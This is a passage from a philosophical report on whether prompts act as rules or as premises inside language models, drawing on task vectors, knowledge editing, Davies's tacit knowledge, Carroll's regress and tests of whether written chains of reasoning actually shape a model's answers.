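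But that difference is between general and particular statements. In a logic textbook, "All men are mortal" is a premise, however many people it covers. The rule of inference leads from "all F are G" and "a is F" to "a is G", and it doesn't mention men. A particular fact can also help answer many queries. Someone who learns that Socrates is a man can work out that he is a mammal, has a liver and was once a child.

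The measurements don't support the reply either. Mazzawi and colleagues' fixed patches reproduced more of the prompt's effect for the dictionary, which is a list of particular facts, than for the capitals instruction, which is a good example of a general rule. If working for more queries with one patch made a prompt more like a rule, the dictionary would be more like a rule than the capitals instruction. The comparison is rough, because the capitals test used new countries, while the dictionary questions were about listed entries.

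The patches might also differ in structure. A task vector shifts the activations by the same amount for every query. A dictionary of unrelated words needs a change that treats each entry differently, and if 32 keys and their values point in independent directions, a linear patch for all of them must have a rank of 32. Researchers could measure this difference, but it tracks how much the prompt adds to what the weights can already do. A newly invented code that replaces each letter with another would need a complicated patch even though it is a rule, while a reminder of a familiar fact might need only a simple shift.

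### Where a rule is stored and what it does

Patches may not separate rules from premises, and neither does the place where the information is stored. A model can use information in its weights as a premise, or information in its prompt as a rule.

| | Works as a premise | Works as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in the weights | A fact about one building, which the model can combine with other facts | A LoRA module trained on capitals |
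| Present only in the context | "Socrates is a man" | Demonstrations of the capitals task, acting through a task vector |

The fact about a building comes from work by Meng and colleagues, which Budding (2025) discusses at length in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. Their method, rank-one model editing, treats an MLP as a store of key–value pairs and replaces the value for one key. After they used it to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model also wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The edit has the same form as the patches in Dherin and colleagues' theorem, but Meng and colleagues actually changed the model's weights, and they did so to insert a particular fact.

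Budding asks whether a language model can be said to know such things at all. She argues that it doesn't have explicit knowledge, because it doesn't look anything up in a list of statements. She also argues that it isn't enough to say its behaviour conforms to a rule, because the same behaviour conforms to many rules. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs could use the ears or the pupils and give the same answers on ordinary pictures.

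Budding places tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, between the two. The main requirement is a causal common factor, one part of the mechanism that takes part in all the transitions of a certain kind. A network has tacit knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location if it uses the same component to answer all questions about that location, but not if it has memorised a separate answer to each. An intervention can distinguish these cases, because changing a common factor changes all the answers, while changing one memorised answer leaves the others alone. Meng and colleagues' edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts untouched, which Budding regards as preliminary evidence for common factors.

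Davies thought that networks of this type would fail his test. They represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so nothing identical in the input could lead both to the same component. Budding replies that similar inputs need only have nearby vectors. That is plausible, but nearness doesn't guarantee that two inputs take the same route through the network. She also mentions a later finding by Hase and colleagues that edits elsewhere in the network succeeded about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the common factor is, if there is one.

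A task vector looks like a causal common factor that a prompt creates for a single run, because changing it changes the answers for both Egypt and Peru. Budding doesn't discuss task vectors, but her reasoning and Davies's worry both seem to apply to them. Opiełka and colleagues found nearly perpendicular vectors for the same concept in different layouts, so a multiple-choice quiz and a list of open questions may not share one factor.

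Davies's test shows whether a system has a piece of information in usable form. A fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location passes the test as easily as any rule, so passing doesn't show whether the information works as a rule or as a premise.

A better sign of a premise is that a reasoner can use it in more than one kind of step. Someone who accepts "All men are mortal" as a premise can conclude that Socrates is mortal. If they hear that Zeus is not mortal, they can also conclude that he isn't a man. They can report the statement, doubt it, or suppose that it is false. A habit of moving from "man" to "mortal" allows only the first step. Ryle called general laws "inference tickets", and a ticket of this sort permits inference in only one direction.

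This test is this report's own suggestion, but some existing results bear on it. Fine-tuned facts that models could recall in only one direction behaved like rules, while the same facts in the prompt behaved like premises. Rules learned from demonstrations would be easy to test directly. After inserting the vector for the country-to-capital task, one could give the model "Cairo" instead of "Egypt", or ask it which task it is doing. If the vector works only as a rule, the model should be unable to answer "Egypt" or name the task. The test isn't infallible, because training on reversed text can produce a separate rule for each direction.

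### Does Carroll's regress reach the weights?

The Tortoise can refuse to draw a conclusion because it treats everything Achilles offers as something to accept first and apply later. A transformer can't postpone the application in this way, because a weight matrix multiplies every vector that reaches it, whatever the prompt contains. The prompt may include Achilles's C, D and E and a thousand more lines, but the weights compute the next token from all of them, and that computation is not another line in the prompt. So the regress can't start in the weights, for much the same reason that Ryle gave for people.

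The absence of a regress shows that the network applies something, but not that it applies the rule in the prompt, or any sensible rule, since even a network with random weights turns any prompt into an output without a regress. The absence of a regress also doesn't answer Boghossian's question of what makes a step an inference rather than just one event causing another. For someone who accepts the Taking Condition, a matrix multiplication is the mere causation that Boghossian wanted to exclude. Millière and Buckner point out that on such demanding accounts, a model without beliefs can't reason at all.

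On the less demanding accounts, it matters whether the weights perform the same step regardless of what the premises are about, and there is some evidence that they can. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on short symbolic programs, in which variables can refer to other variables in a chain. The model at first used shortcuts tied to particular content, but by the end of training it had learned a procedure for following the chain that worked for any variable and value.

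For language models the findings are more mixed. One study in their survey found a general mechanism for syllogisms, but other parts of the model could override it when a conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. Such a model might be less reliable at concluding that a man is immortal than that he is mortal, even when both conclusions follow from their premises. People have similar trouble with valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions, so this alone doesn't show that the models aren't reasoning.

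A stated rule also sets a standard for correct answers, which a disposition can't easily do. Suppose a model is given the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and answers "Alexandria" for Egypt. If its rule were simply whatever its weights make it do, Alexandria would be correct. We call it a mistake because the instruction was to give the capital, which is Cairo. Millière and Buckner likewise require that representations be capable of being wrong, and they describe theories that derive the standard from what training selected an internal state to do. For a rule that first appears in a prompt, training can have selected only the general practice of following prompts, so the particular standard has to come from the text. The text therefore matters as the standard even if the model follows the rule through a vector and doesn't use the words again.

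### Rules that a model writes down

The rule discussed so far acts within a single forward pass, which computes one token. Models that reason in writing can also state a rule and then refer to it. Given the input "Turkey", such a model might write that the task is to name the capital, that Istanbul is the largest city but not the capital, and that the answer is therefore Ankara.

Once the model has written the rule, it is a sentence in the context, with keys and values like any other. It is then literally a premise, which a reader can check, quote or object to. This is the closest a language model comes to Smolensky's conscious rule interpreter. He imagined a system that proves theorems, in which an intuitive processor proposes steps and the rule interpreter checks them. By writing, a model can also solve some problems that need more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, because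 each written step provides a starting point for the next.

A model that cites a rule to say that its premises support its conclusion may still fail the Taking Condition, because the cited rule may have no effect on the conclusion. According to Millière and Buckner, the validity of a written chain of reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct, and some models did better after training on chains that were invalid or made no sense. When a person writes out a proof, we normally assume that each line depended on the ones before it, but with a model we have to check.

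The same caution applies to rules that researchers read from activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the analogy of block letters spelling a word that are thrown into a pond. Suitable equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. Similarly, a model may not use a rule that a probe finds in its hidden state or that a reader finds in its chain of thought.

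An experimenter can easily edit a written rule to test whether the model uses it. In the chain about Turkey, one could change the first sentence so that the task is to name the largest city, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the answer changes from Ankara to Istanbul, the model is using the sentence. If the model still answers "Ankara", either the sentence had no effect or the original instruction earlier in the prompt overrode it. To tell which, the experimenter would have to change that instruction as well.

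Even a model that passes this test takes the last step without citing anything. Its chain contains the sentence about the largest city, the name of the country and perhaps a remark that the answer follows. Whatever the chain contains, the model still has to run its weights once more to get from there to "Istanbul".
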